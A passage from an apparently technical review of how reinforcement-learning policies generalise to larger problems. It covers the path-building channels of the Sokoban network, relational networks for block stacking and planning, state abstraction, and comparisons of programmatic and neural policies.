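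Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed a plan itself. Probes given the original board instead of the network's memory did far worse. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they matched the agent's later moves better when the network had more computation time. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, a similar probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

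A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also steered the network, much as Swann and colleagues steered π₀.₅. They added the probe's weights for a direction, or for "never", to the 32 numbers at a square. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, then added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction on the first square of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long route, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random patterns of similar size. In another 200 levels, the same method made the agent push a box along the longer route 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

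Bush and colleagues marked only the start of the long route, and the network computed the rest. This is better evidence of planning than Grant and colleagues got from robot models by inserting a complete recording of another task's activations.

Their levels were simple. On hard levels from the standard collection, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the next push with their own probes and succeeded 49% of the time, or 83% if success in any of the three alternative directions counted. The attempts tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box.

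### Channels that store paths

The probes were more complicated than necessary. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network and found that many store the plan directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed right.

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
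|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

The first three rows are the path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover later moves. This lets the network plan two pushes from the same square in different directions by keeping the later one in a long-term channel until the first is done.

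To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values a group of channels carried over from the previous move, while letting the network recalculate those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. Changing the values in the box and agent channels redirected the agent's next move in 88% of cases.

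### Extending a path by hand

The kernels that connect these channels build the path. Suppose a corridor has a box on square 2 and a target on square 8. The finished plan should have high values in the "box right" channel on squares 2 to 7. The real network adds up many contributions and passes them through nonlinear functions, but a simplified rule is enough to show the principle:

new value = the largest of (own value, 0.8 × left neighbour, 0.8 × right neighbour).

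The network first detects the objects on the board and marks the ends of the path. Here it assigns 1 to square 2, where the box is, and to square 7, from which a push to the right would move the box onto the target. Negative signals keep square 1, behind the box, and square 8, the target, at zero.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
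| After one update | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

After two updates, each using only information from the neighbouring squares, the two halves meet and the agent has a complete path for the box.

Other kernels handle corners by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "box right" to "box down". These kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

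Walls produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it, so another path can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 512 levels by finding places where a planned move had lost more than half its strength beside a negative value. When they made the negative value positive, the planned move kept its strength in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses.

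If two paths lead to the target, the channels for different directions suppress each other. Suppose "down" has a value of 1 and "right" 0.9 at the box's square, and each update subtracts half of the other's value. After one update they are 0.55 and 0.4, after two they are 0.35 and 0.125, and after three "right" has dropped to zero. In the real network, each direction also reinforces itself, which keeps the winning direction's value high.

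This procedure usually picks the shorter path because that path's two ends meet first. But Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose a 13-square path over a 7-square one by filling in both in advance until each had two squares missing. The network chose the longer path because its missing squares lay on a straight line, where the kernels are stronger. The network had learned something close to "take the path that connects first with a strong signal", which normally gives the same answer as "take the shortest path".

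### How a local operation becomes a general procedure

The Sokoban network's computation is local in the sense that it updates each square mainly from the squares next to it. This differs from a local response, which depends on the nearest training examples. The network doesn't compare the level with training levels, and its kernels can build a path through a layout unlike any of them.

Weight sharing makes the operation independent of position, so a kernel that has learned to extend a path from square 3 to square 4 can also extend one from square 33 to square 34. Weight sharing also keeps the number of weights independent of the board's size. A layer that connected every input square to every output square would need 10,000 weights for a single channel on a 10 by 10 board, and 2.56 million on a 40 by 40 board. A 3 by 3 kernel has nine weights on both. Relational networks similarly handle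 problems with more objects by applying shared operations to the objects and the relations between them.

The network is recurrent, meaning that it uses the same layers repeatedly, so its plan can extend further with more updates. A signal moves one square per update, so a path built from both ends needs about half as many updates as it has squares. This is probably part of why thinking steps help. On a 20 by 20 board, the plan had spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

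Two parts of the network are not local. One sends averages and maximum values for the whole board back into the layers. The other is the final stage, which has separate weights for every square, so it works only on a 10 by 10 board. To try larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with small probes that read the next move from the last layer. The probes chose the same move as the original stage 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels.

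They then tested the network on levels from other collections, without retraining the layers.

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training boards. The falling success rate is hard to interpret because larger levels are often harder in other ways and the substitute stage makes its own errors. But a policy tied to particular squares could not have solved any level in the last row.

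A network that shares weights and repeats its updates does not necessarily learn a general procedure. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on puzzles and algorithms, and distinguished larger problems from problems of the same size that need more steps. When the task was to find connections in a graph, networks that did well on the training sizes failed completely on larger graphs. Running more updates could also turn correct answers into wrong ones. On additions with longer carries than in training, one kind of network was right 95% of the time after 32 updates and 5% after 128.

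Accuracy held up when further updates left the answer unchanged. A training penalty on the size of the last update encouraged this stability, and removing the penalty cut success on harder Sudoku puzzles from 34% to 3%. The Sokoban network had no such penalty, and extra thinking steps can also make it fail on a level it would otherwise solve. It solved one level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

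### The plan fades on large boards

Taufeeque and colleagues built simple, easily enlarged zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes through a series of long lanes. The network solved every board up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however many thinking steps it had. This suggests that a lack of thinking time was not the only problem.

On a 40 by 40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the values in the path channels for boxes shrink as the path grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. They attribute this to training on small boards, where the kernels only had to be strong enough to connect boxes and targets that were fairly close together.

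They then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2, without any further training. The network could now solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, as well as the 40 by 40 level. On much larger boards the plan faded again. A factor of 1.4 made the values on the 40 by 40 board change chaotically, and the plan got stuck in a loop. (The main text of the paper recommends 1.4, but its detailed account credits the success to 1.2.)

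The simplified corridor rule shows why small changes to the factor matter so much. Each square passes on 0.8 of its value, so the strength of a path that starts at 1 falls as follows.

| Share passed on | After 10 squares | After 15 squares | After 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 0.96 (0.8 × 1.2) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 1.12 (0.8 × 1.4) | 3.1 | 5.5 | 93 |

Every path eventually fades if the share is below 1, but a share above 1 makes values grow with distance, even along false starts that the network should erase. The real network's nonlinear functions limit its values, so they can't reach 93, but wrong paths could still stay too strong to remove.

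### General in form, bounded in range

The network extends paths by the same rule everywhere on the board, but the rule works only over a limited distance, so it is neither a lookup nor a fully global rule. The tanh controllers for the double integrator had a similar limit. They used a single formula for every state, but far from the origin its output stopped changing with distance.

Tests slightly beyond the training range can miss this kind of limit. The zig-zag levels at 15 by 15 are larger than any training board, and perfect success on them would suggest that board size doesn't matter. The limit also may not depend on board size. If fading is the cause, the network should still push a box to a nearby target on a huge board, but fail on a smaller board if the path is long enough.

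Knowing the mechanism also affects the choice of remedy. A lookup policy would need examples of long paths, whereas the Sokoban network already had the right operation and needed stronger weights. This repair only moved the limit further out, and the evidence for it comes from a few specially built levels, with no success rate over a varied set of large boards.

Training can apparently produce better generalisation to larger problems. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about 10,000 parameters in which every square sees only its immediate neighbours. It solved all test mazes of 201 by 201 squares, where an earlier recurrent network had solved 74%. During training, the researchers often restarted the network from its own earlier results and disturbed those results with noise and damage. Good performance on larger problems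 depended on this, probably because the network had to learn to preserve and repair partial solutions over many updates.

Local updates therefore don't inevitably cause fading. But their network ran for 13,000 updates on the largest mazes and the earlier one for only 2,000, so comparing the two success rates doesn't isolate the effect of training. Mazes are also easier than Sokoban, because no move can make a maze unsolvable.

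Problems can go beyond the training set in ways other than size. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) describes a network that had approximately learned to solve mazes by filling in dead ends until only the route was left. This method works in a maze of any size as long as it has no loops. The network failed on mazes with loops, because a loop has no dead end to fill. It also failed when the starting square was not a dead end, although the dead-end method can handle that case, so this description of the network's rule was incomplete.

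### What remains unexplained

Researchers disagree about whether the Sokoban network searches. Bush and colleagues describe its procedure as a search from both ends that evaluates and revises several plans at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for a predicted value for each plan and found none. They also found that the thinking time the network needed on a level was only weakly related to the amount of work a standard search program needed to solve it.

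The path channels partly reconcile these views. They hold competing paths side by side, and a path's strength acts somewhat like a value. But this strength doesn't measure the reward for following the path, since it leaves out the penalty for each move.

Twenty-one of the 96 channels still have no clear meaning. Nobody has explained how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, although it sometimes alternates between boxes in a way that saves steps. Its choice of plan can also change when an obstacle has a slightly different shape or the agent starts one square away, even when the best solution stays the same. The path-building kernels don't explain this sensitivity, which resembles the Amidar agent's sensitivity to a single filled line.

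Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks of the same design, so the procedure is not specific to one training run. They haven't analysed other designs in the same detail. In the 2024 study, a ResNet also contained a readable long-term plan, but because it has no memory between moves, it recalculated the plan from scratch at every move. Whether the ResNet builds paths with similar kernels is unknown.

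## Policies trained on small problems and tested on larger ones

The Sokoban network's plans faded on larger boards, although it built paths with the same operation everywhere. Block stacking is a simpler problem for studying the effect of problem size, because a known rule solves it for any number of blocks. The blocks stand in stacks on a table, the agent can move only the top block of a stack, and the goal is a particular arrangement, such as a tower with block a on b and b on c.

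### A rule for any number of blocks

The simplest rule is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. With n blocks, this takes at most 2(n − 1) moves. A lookup table that stores a move for every arrangement grows much faster, since four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, seven have 37,633 and ten have about 59 million. A lookup table for four blocks also has no entry for any state with a fifth block.

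A policy that receives only the current state needs a slightly more careful rule to avoid taking apart what it has just built. A block is settled if it stands where the goal requires and every block beneath it is also settled. If an unsettled block stands on another block, the policy moves the top block of that stack to the table. Otherwise, it puts the next block of the goal in place.

An ordinary neural network can't easily express this rule, because it has a fixed set of inputs and outputs with separate weights for each. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network with 7 × 7 × 7 inputs, one for each combination of block, column and height. In training with four blocks, at least 147 of the 343 inputs are always 0. The weights on those inputs never change, so they still have their random starting values when a fifth block appears. The number of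 possible moves also grows, from 25 with four blocks to 64 with seven. The network also has to learn again for block b whatever it learns about moving block a.

### One function for every object

A relational network takes in a set of objects and the facts that hold among them, such as "block a is on block b", and applies the same small functions to all of them. It has no input reserved for any particular object, such as block a. One common type is the graph neural network, which *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) describes as a standard choice for policies that must work at many problem sizes.

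Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, give every object a list of 64 numbers, all 0 at the start. For each fact, a small network takes the lists of the objects involved and produces a message for each object. Every object then updates its list:

new list = U(old list, combined messages),

where U is another small network that all objects share. This happens 30 times with the same weights. Extra blocks add messages but no weights.

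The output must also work for any number of objects, so the policy scores each state that a single move could lead to, rather than having one output per move. To compute a score, it compares each object's list before and after the move and adds up the results.

Such a network could compute which blocks are settled. The first update marks blocks that belong on the table and are there. Each later update marks any block that stands on the right block if the lower one is already marked. A correct stack of four needs four updates. With only three, the network would never mark the fourth block, so a policy building a tower of five would put that block in place, take it down again and repeat forever.

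*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) analyses such limits more generally. It measures a problem's difficulty by how many conditions a planner must keep true while working backwards from the goal. To clear block b, for example, the planner first clears the block on top of it, then moves that block away. The number of conditions doesn't grow with the number of blocks, so a relational network of fixed width can represent a policy, though it may need more layers for taller stacks. Mao and colleagues think no ordinary network or transformer of fixed size is likely to solve Sokoban in general.

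### A network that did worse than chance

Jiang and Luo compared their ordinary network with a policy made of logical rules. Their method generates many candidate rules from templates, gives each a weight and adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning. One task was to unstack a column of blocks and another was to stack scattered blocks into a column. For each task, training always began from the same arrangement of four blocks. The agent received 1 point for finishing, lost 0.02 for each move and could make at most 50 moves.

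| Task and starting arrangement | Logical rules | Ordinary network | Random moves | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack, as in training | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.81 | 0.94 |
| Unstack, top two blocks swapped | 0.94 | −0.94 | −0.83 | 0.94 |
| Unstack, seven blocks | 0.87 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.88 |
| Stack, as in training | 0.91 | 0.94 | −0.29 | 0.94 |
| Stack, two blocks swapped | 0.91 | −0.98 | −0.24 | 0.94 |
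| Stack, five blocks | 0.89 | −0.98 | −0.72 | 0.92 |

A score of −0.98 means that the agent never finished. Random play sometimes reaches the solution by chance. But a network that gives an illegal move a high probability probably repeats it until time runs out, because the move leaves the blocks where they are. Jiang and Luo concluded that the network seemed to remember only the best routes from training.

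The logical rules were general but incomplete. In the stacking task, they amounted to moving a free block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. They gave no move when all the blocks were on the floor, as they were at the start of training, so the agent had to move at random until it had built a column.

Swapping two blocks doesn't change the size of the problem, so unused inputs for extra blocks can't explain why the network failed there. Training from a single arrangement may explain it, and Jiang and Luo's other test supports this. An agent had to walk around a cliff on a 5 by 5 grid, and the ordinary network failed from three new starting squares. In a version where wind pushed the agent downwards 10% of the time, the network scored 0.84 to 0.92 from the same squares, better than the logical rules. The wind had probably made the agent pass through more of the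 grid in training.

The network failed on grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7, with or without wind. On the 7 by 7 grid without wind, it scored −1.12, exactly the score for repeating the six-step route from the smaller training grid, which ends in the cliff on the larger one. This looks like a memorised route, but the network received only the agent's coordinates, and no policy could detect from those alone that the grid had grown. The logical policy also received the number of the last column.

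### Ten planning problems

Ståhlberg and colleagues avoided the narrow training by drawing training states evenly from all the states reachable in small problems. They updated the policy after a single move from each state, and following the policy for longer stretches made the results worse. They then tested the policies on mostly larger problems. The table shows the share solved by the version that considered every possible next state in training.

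| Problem | Training size | Test size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Blocks, several towers | small | up to 20 blocks | 26 of 26 |
| Gripper: carry balls to another room | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
| Miconic: run a lift | up to 8 floors | up to 59 floors | 30 of 30 |
| Visitall: visit cells of a grid | up to 3 × 3 or 4 × 2 | 4 × 4 to 10 × 10 | 24 of 24 |
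| Delivery: carry packages across a grid | smaller instances | up to 9 × 9 | 24 of 24 |
| Reward: collect items among obstacles | up to 10 wide | 15–25 wide | 12 of 15 |
| Grid: find keys and open doors | smaller instances | up to 9 × 7 | 11 of 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 15 of 22 |
| Logistics: deliver by truck and plane | smaller instances | up to 6 packages | 8 of 22 |

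In these tests, the policy always took the most probable move that didn't lead back to a state it had already visited. Avoiding visited states helped on some problems. When the policy instead chose moves at random according to their probabilities and was allowed to revisit states, it still solved every Blocks, Gripper and Miconic problem, but no Logistics problems.

The policy's plans for Blocks were also short. A conventional planner found the shortest plan for 16 of the one-tower problems within ten minutes, and the policy's plans for those problems had the same total length, 476 moves. No compact policy is likely to find the shortest plan for every block problem, because that task is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently at all sizes. A general policy usually has to make some unnecessary moves, as the unstack-everything rule does.

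### What the networks could not express

In Logistics, a good policy must depend on whether the vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city. The network can represent that the vehicle and the destination are each in some city, but not always whether they are in the same one. Graph networks of this kind can express only properties that first-order logic can define with two variables and counting, and this one requires three variables. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added a fact indicating whether each package was in the right city, the policy solved 91% of the problems.

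The policy solved all of the problems when the training objective was also changed from finding the shortest plan to reaching the goal without going in circles. On problems where the shortest plan was known, the original policy's plans had been about 64 times as long as necessary, while the new policy's plans were 11% longer than necessary.

The Reward failures were simpler to explain, because some items were more than 30 steps away. Information travels one step per update, so with 30 updates the network can't measure a path longer than 30 steps. The three-update network for settled blocks also has a limited range.

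In Spanner, the policies failed on problems with more nuts or spanners than in training, although two-variable logic is enough to recognise unsolvable states. When Ståhlberg and colleagues replaced the network's value estimates in training with exact values for every training state, the resulting policy solved every problem. Inaccurate values for unsolvable states therefore seem to have caused the failure.

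Newer policies of this family work on much larger problems. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies in Classical Planning* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) adds a lookahead search that lets the policy jump over several moves. In tests aimed at competition problems with thousands of objects, the resulting policies did better than earlier learned policies and LAMA, a conventional planner.

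### Fewer abstract states

A graph network leaves out the names of blocks, which don't matter for the rule. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies more generally how much a policy should leave out. Its agent can't observe the full state, so it relies on its history of observations and actions. An abstraction sorts these histories into groups, called abstract states, and the policy responds the same way to every history in a group.

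Their main theorem concerns a policy that is optimal for the abstract training problem but starts from different states in testing. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most an amount proportional to

(approximation error + mismatch error) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The approximation error comes from grouping histories that lead to different rewards or next states. The mismatch error measures how much the abstract problem in training differs from the one in testing. Errors count in proportion to how often the learned policy and the best policy reach the states concerned during testing.

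More groups can reduce the approximation error but leave more of them unvisited in training. If the visit frequencies in training and testing are random and unrelated, the expected share of test visits to unfamiliar groups is

(n − 1)/(T + n − 1),

for n groups and T training steps. With 1,000 steps, this is 0.7% for 8 groups and 50% for 1,000. Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that the loss follows a U shape, with the best number of groups in between.

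The mathematics supports the rising side of the U better than the falling side. To explain the falling side, the bound on the error in predicting next states would need to shrink as n grows, but it approaches a constant. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it can't prove that a small number of groups is necessary.

In Mustakim and Lehnert's main experiment, an agent on an endless grid looked for a goal and learned after each step only whether it had moved closer or farther away. The policy was a table that listed, for each recent history, how often each action was the best one. They filled the table using starts within three steps of the goal and tested the policy from 10, 50 and 100 steps away. A history of four steps worked best. One or two steps gave too little information about the direction of the goal, while longer histories were often missing from the table,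 and the agent then moved at random. The number of mistakes grew with the distance to the goal, but the ratio of mistakes to distance did not.

In a second experiment, a sign at the start told the agent whether to go left or right along a corridor, and every later observation was blank until the goal. A table that kept only the sign worked at any distance, but as the distance grew, one that kept the whole history soon did no better than random moves, because training had included no histories that long.

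All these policies were lookup tables, so even a lookup table can work on larger problems if its entries leave out everything that changes with problem size. However, Mustakim and Lehnert chose the abstractions by hand and leave open how a neural network could learn them.

### Programs against networks

Writing a policy as a short program also restricts what it can depend on, and early studies found that programs worked in new settings where networks failed. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a search for programs that imitate a neural driver in the racing simulator TORCS. One such program sets the accelerator from the gap between the engine's speed and a target, which is slightly higher near the middle of the track. The programs finished all four new tracks, while the neural drivers crashed on every one.

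*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) reports a similar result for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Programs developed on an 8 by 8 maze and a 12 by 12 staircase kept perfect scores on 100 by 100 grids, where the neural policies scored 0.04 at most. But one of the neural policies took the whole grid as input and couldn't accept a larger one, so the researchers retrained it from scratch at the new size. Its score of zero therefore shows a failure to learn on the larger grid, not a failure to generalise. In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), a method that combines programs with a state machine also had a smaller drop in score than other methods when tasks became up to 16 times as long.

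Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, retested networks on TORCS, Karel and a parking task after changing how they trained. In TORCS, they suspected that the programs coped with sharp turns because they drove more slowly. The reward for driving is

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is speed, θ is the car's angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. In the centre of the track, driving faster increases the reward while θ is below 45 degrees if β is 1, but only below about 27 degrees if β is 0.5. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5 to make the networks more cautious.

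Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Ten of those also finished one new track and nine finished the other. On the harder track, only 4 of 15 learned to complete it, but all four then finished both new tracks. Networks can therefore generalise to these new tracks, though most never learned to complete their training track. The programs' advantage also can't come only from caution, because on the easier training track the program took 1:01 per lap, while the cautious networks averaged 1:17, and it still finished both new tracks.

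On the Karel tasks, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same simple observations that the programs used, such as whether the square ahead was clear, plus the robot's last action. The last action helps because going up a staircase can look the same as going down. The table shows scores on 100 by 100 grids after training on small ones.

| Karel task | Programs | Small network with last action |
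|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Collect markers in four corners | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The network's success on a much larger grid than it was trained on doesn't show that it learned a global rule. With four yes-or-no observations and five possible last actions, it can receive only 80 different inputs, whatever the grid's size. A lookup table with 80 entries could store the whole policy, and all the inputs the network receives on the larger grid may have already occurred in training.

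In the parking task, a car had to leave a space between two others, and the gap was narrower in testing than in training. The networks' average success fell from 86% in training to 18% in testing, and the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. The programs kept more of their performance, but neither kind of policy was reliable. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test starts, and none of 15 networks did.

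Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs have a clearer advantage on tasks that need a data structure that can grow with the problem, such as a queue. As an example, they built a maze without continuous walls to follow. A language model wrote a program that used breadth-first search, which explores all squares one step away, then two, and so on, keeping a queue of squares still to explore. The program solved every test maze at both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100, while a network with memory scored about 0.1 at both sizes.

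This comparison is weak evidence about generalisation, because the network had not learned the small mazes either. The program also read the whole map and the goal's position, although Rajabpour and colleagues had proposed the task for an agent that senses only the squares around it. The comparison does show that a program can contain an exact method for mazes of any size, which a network would have to approximate with its weights.

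Like the short pendulum formulas, programs are easier to check than networks. The 2018 study proved limits on how sharply its programs could change the steering, but such a proof was impractical for its neural driver. Writing a policy as a program doesn't ensure that it works on larger problems, however. In *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026), language models wrote programs for a transport problem. As the problem's size rose from 10 towards 100, the programs soon solved almost nothing. Each run had a one-minute limit, so some programs may have been too slow rather than wrong.
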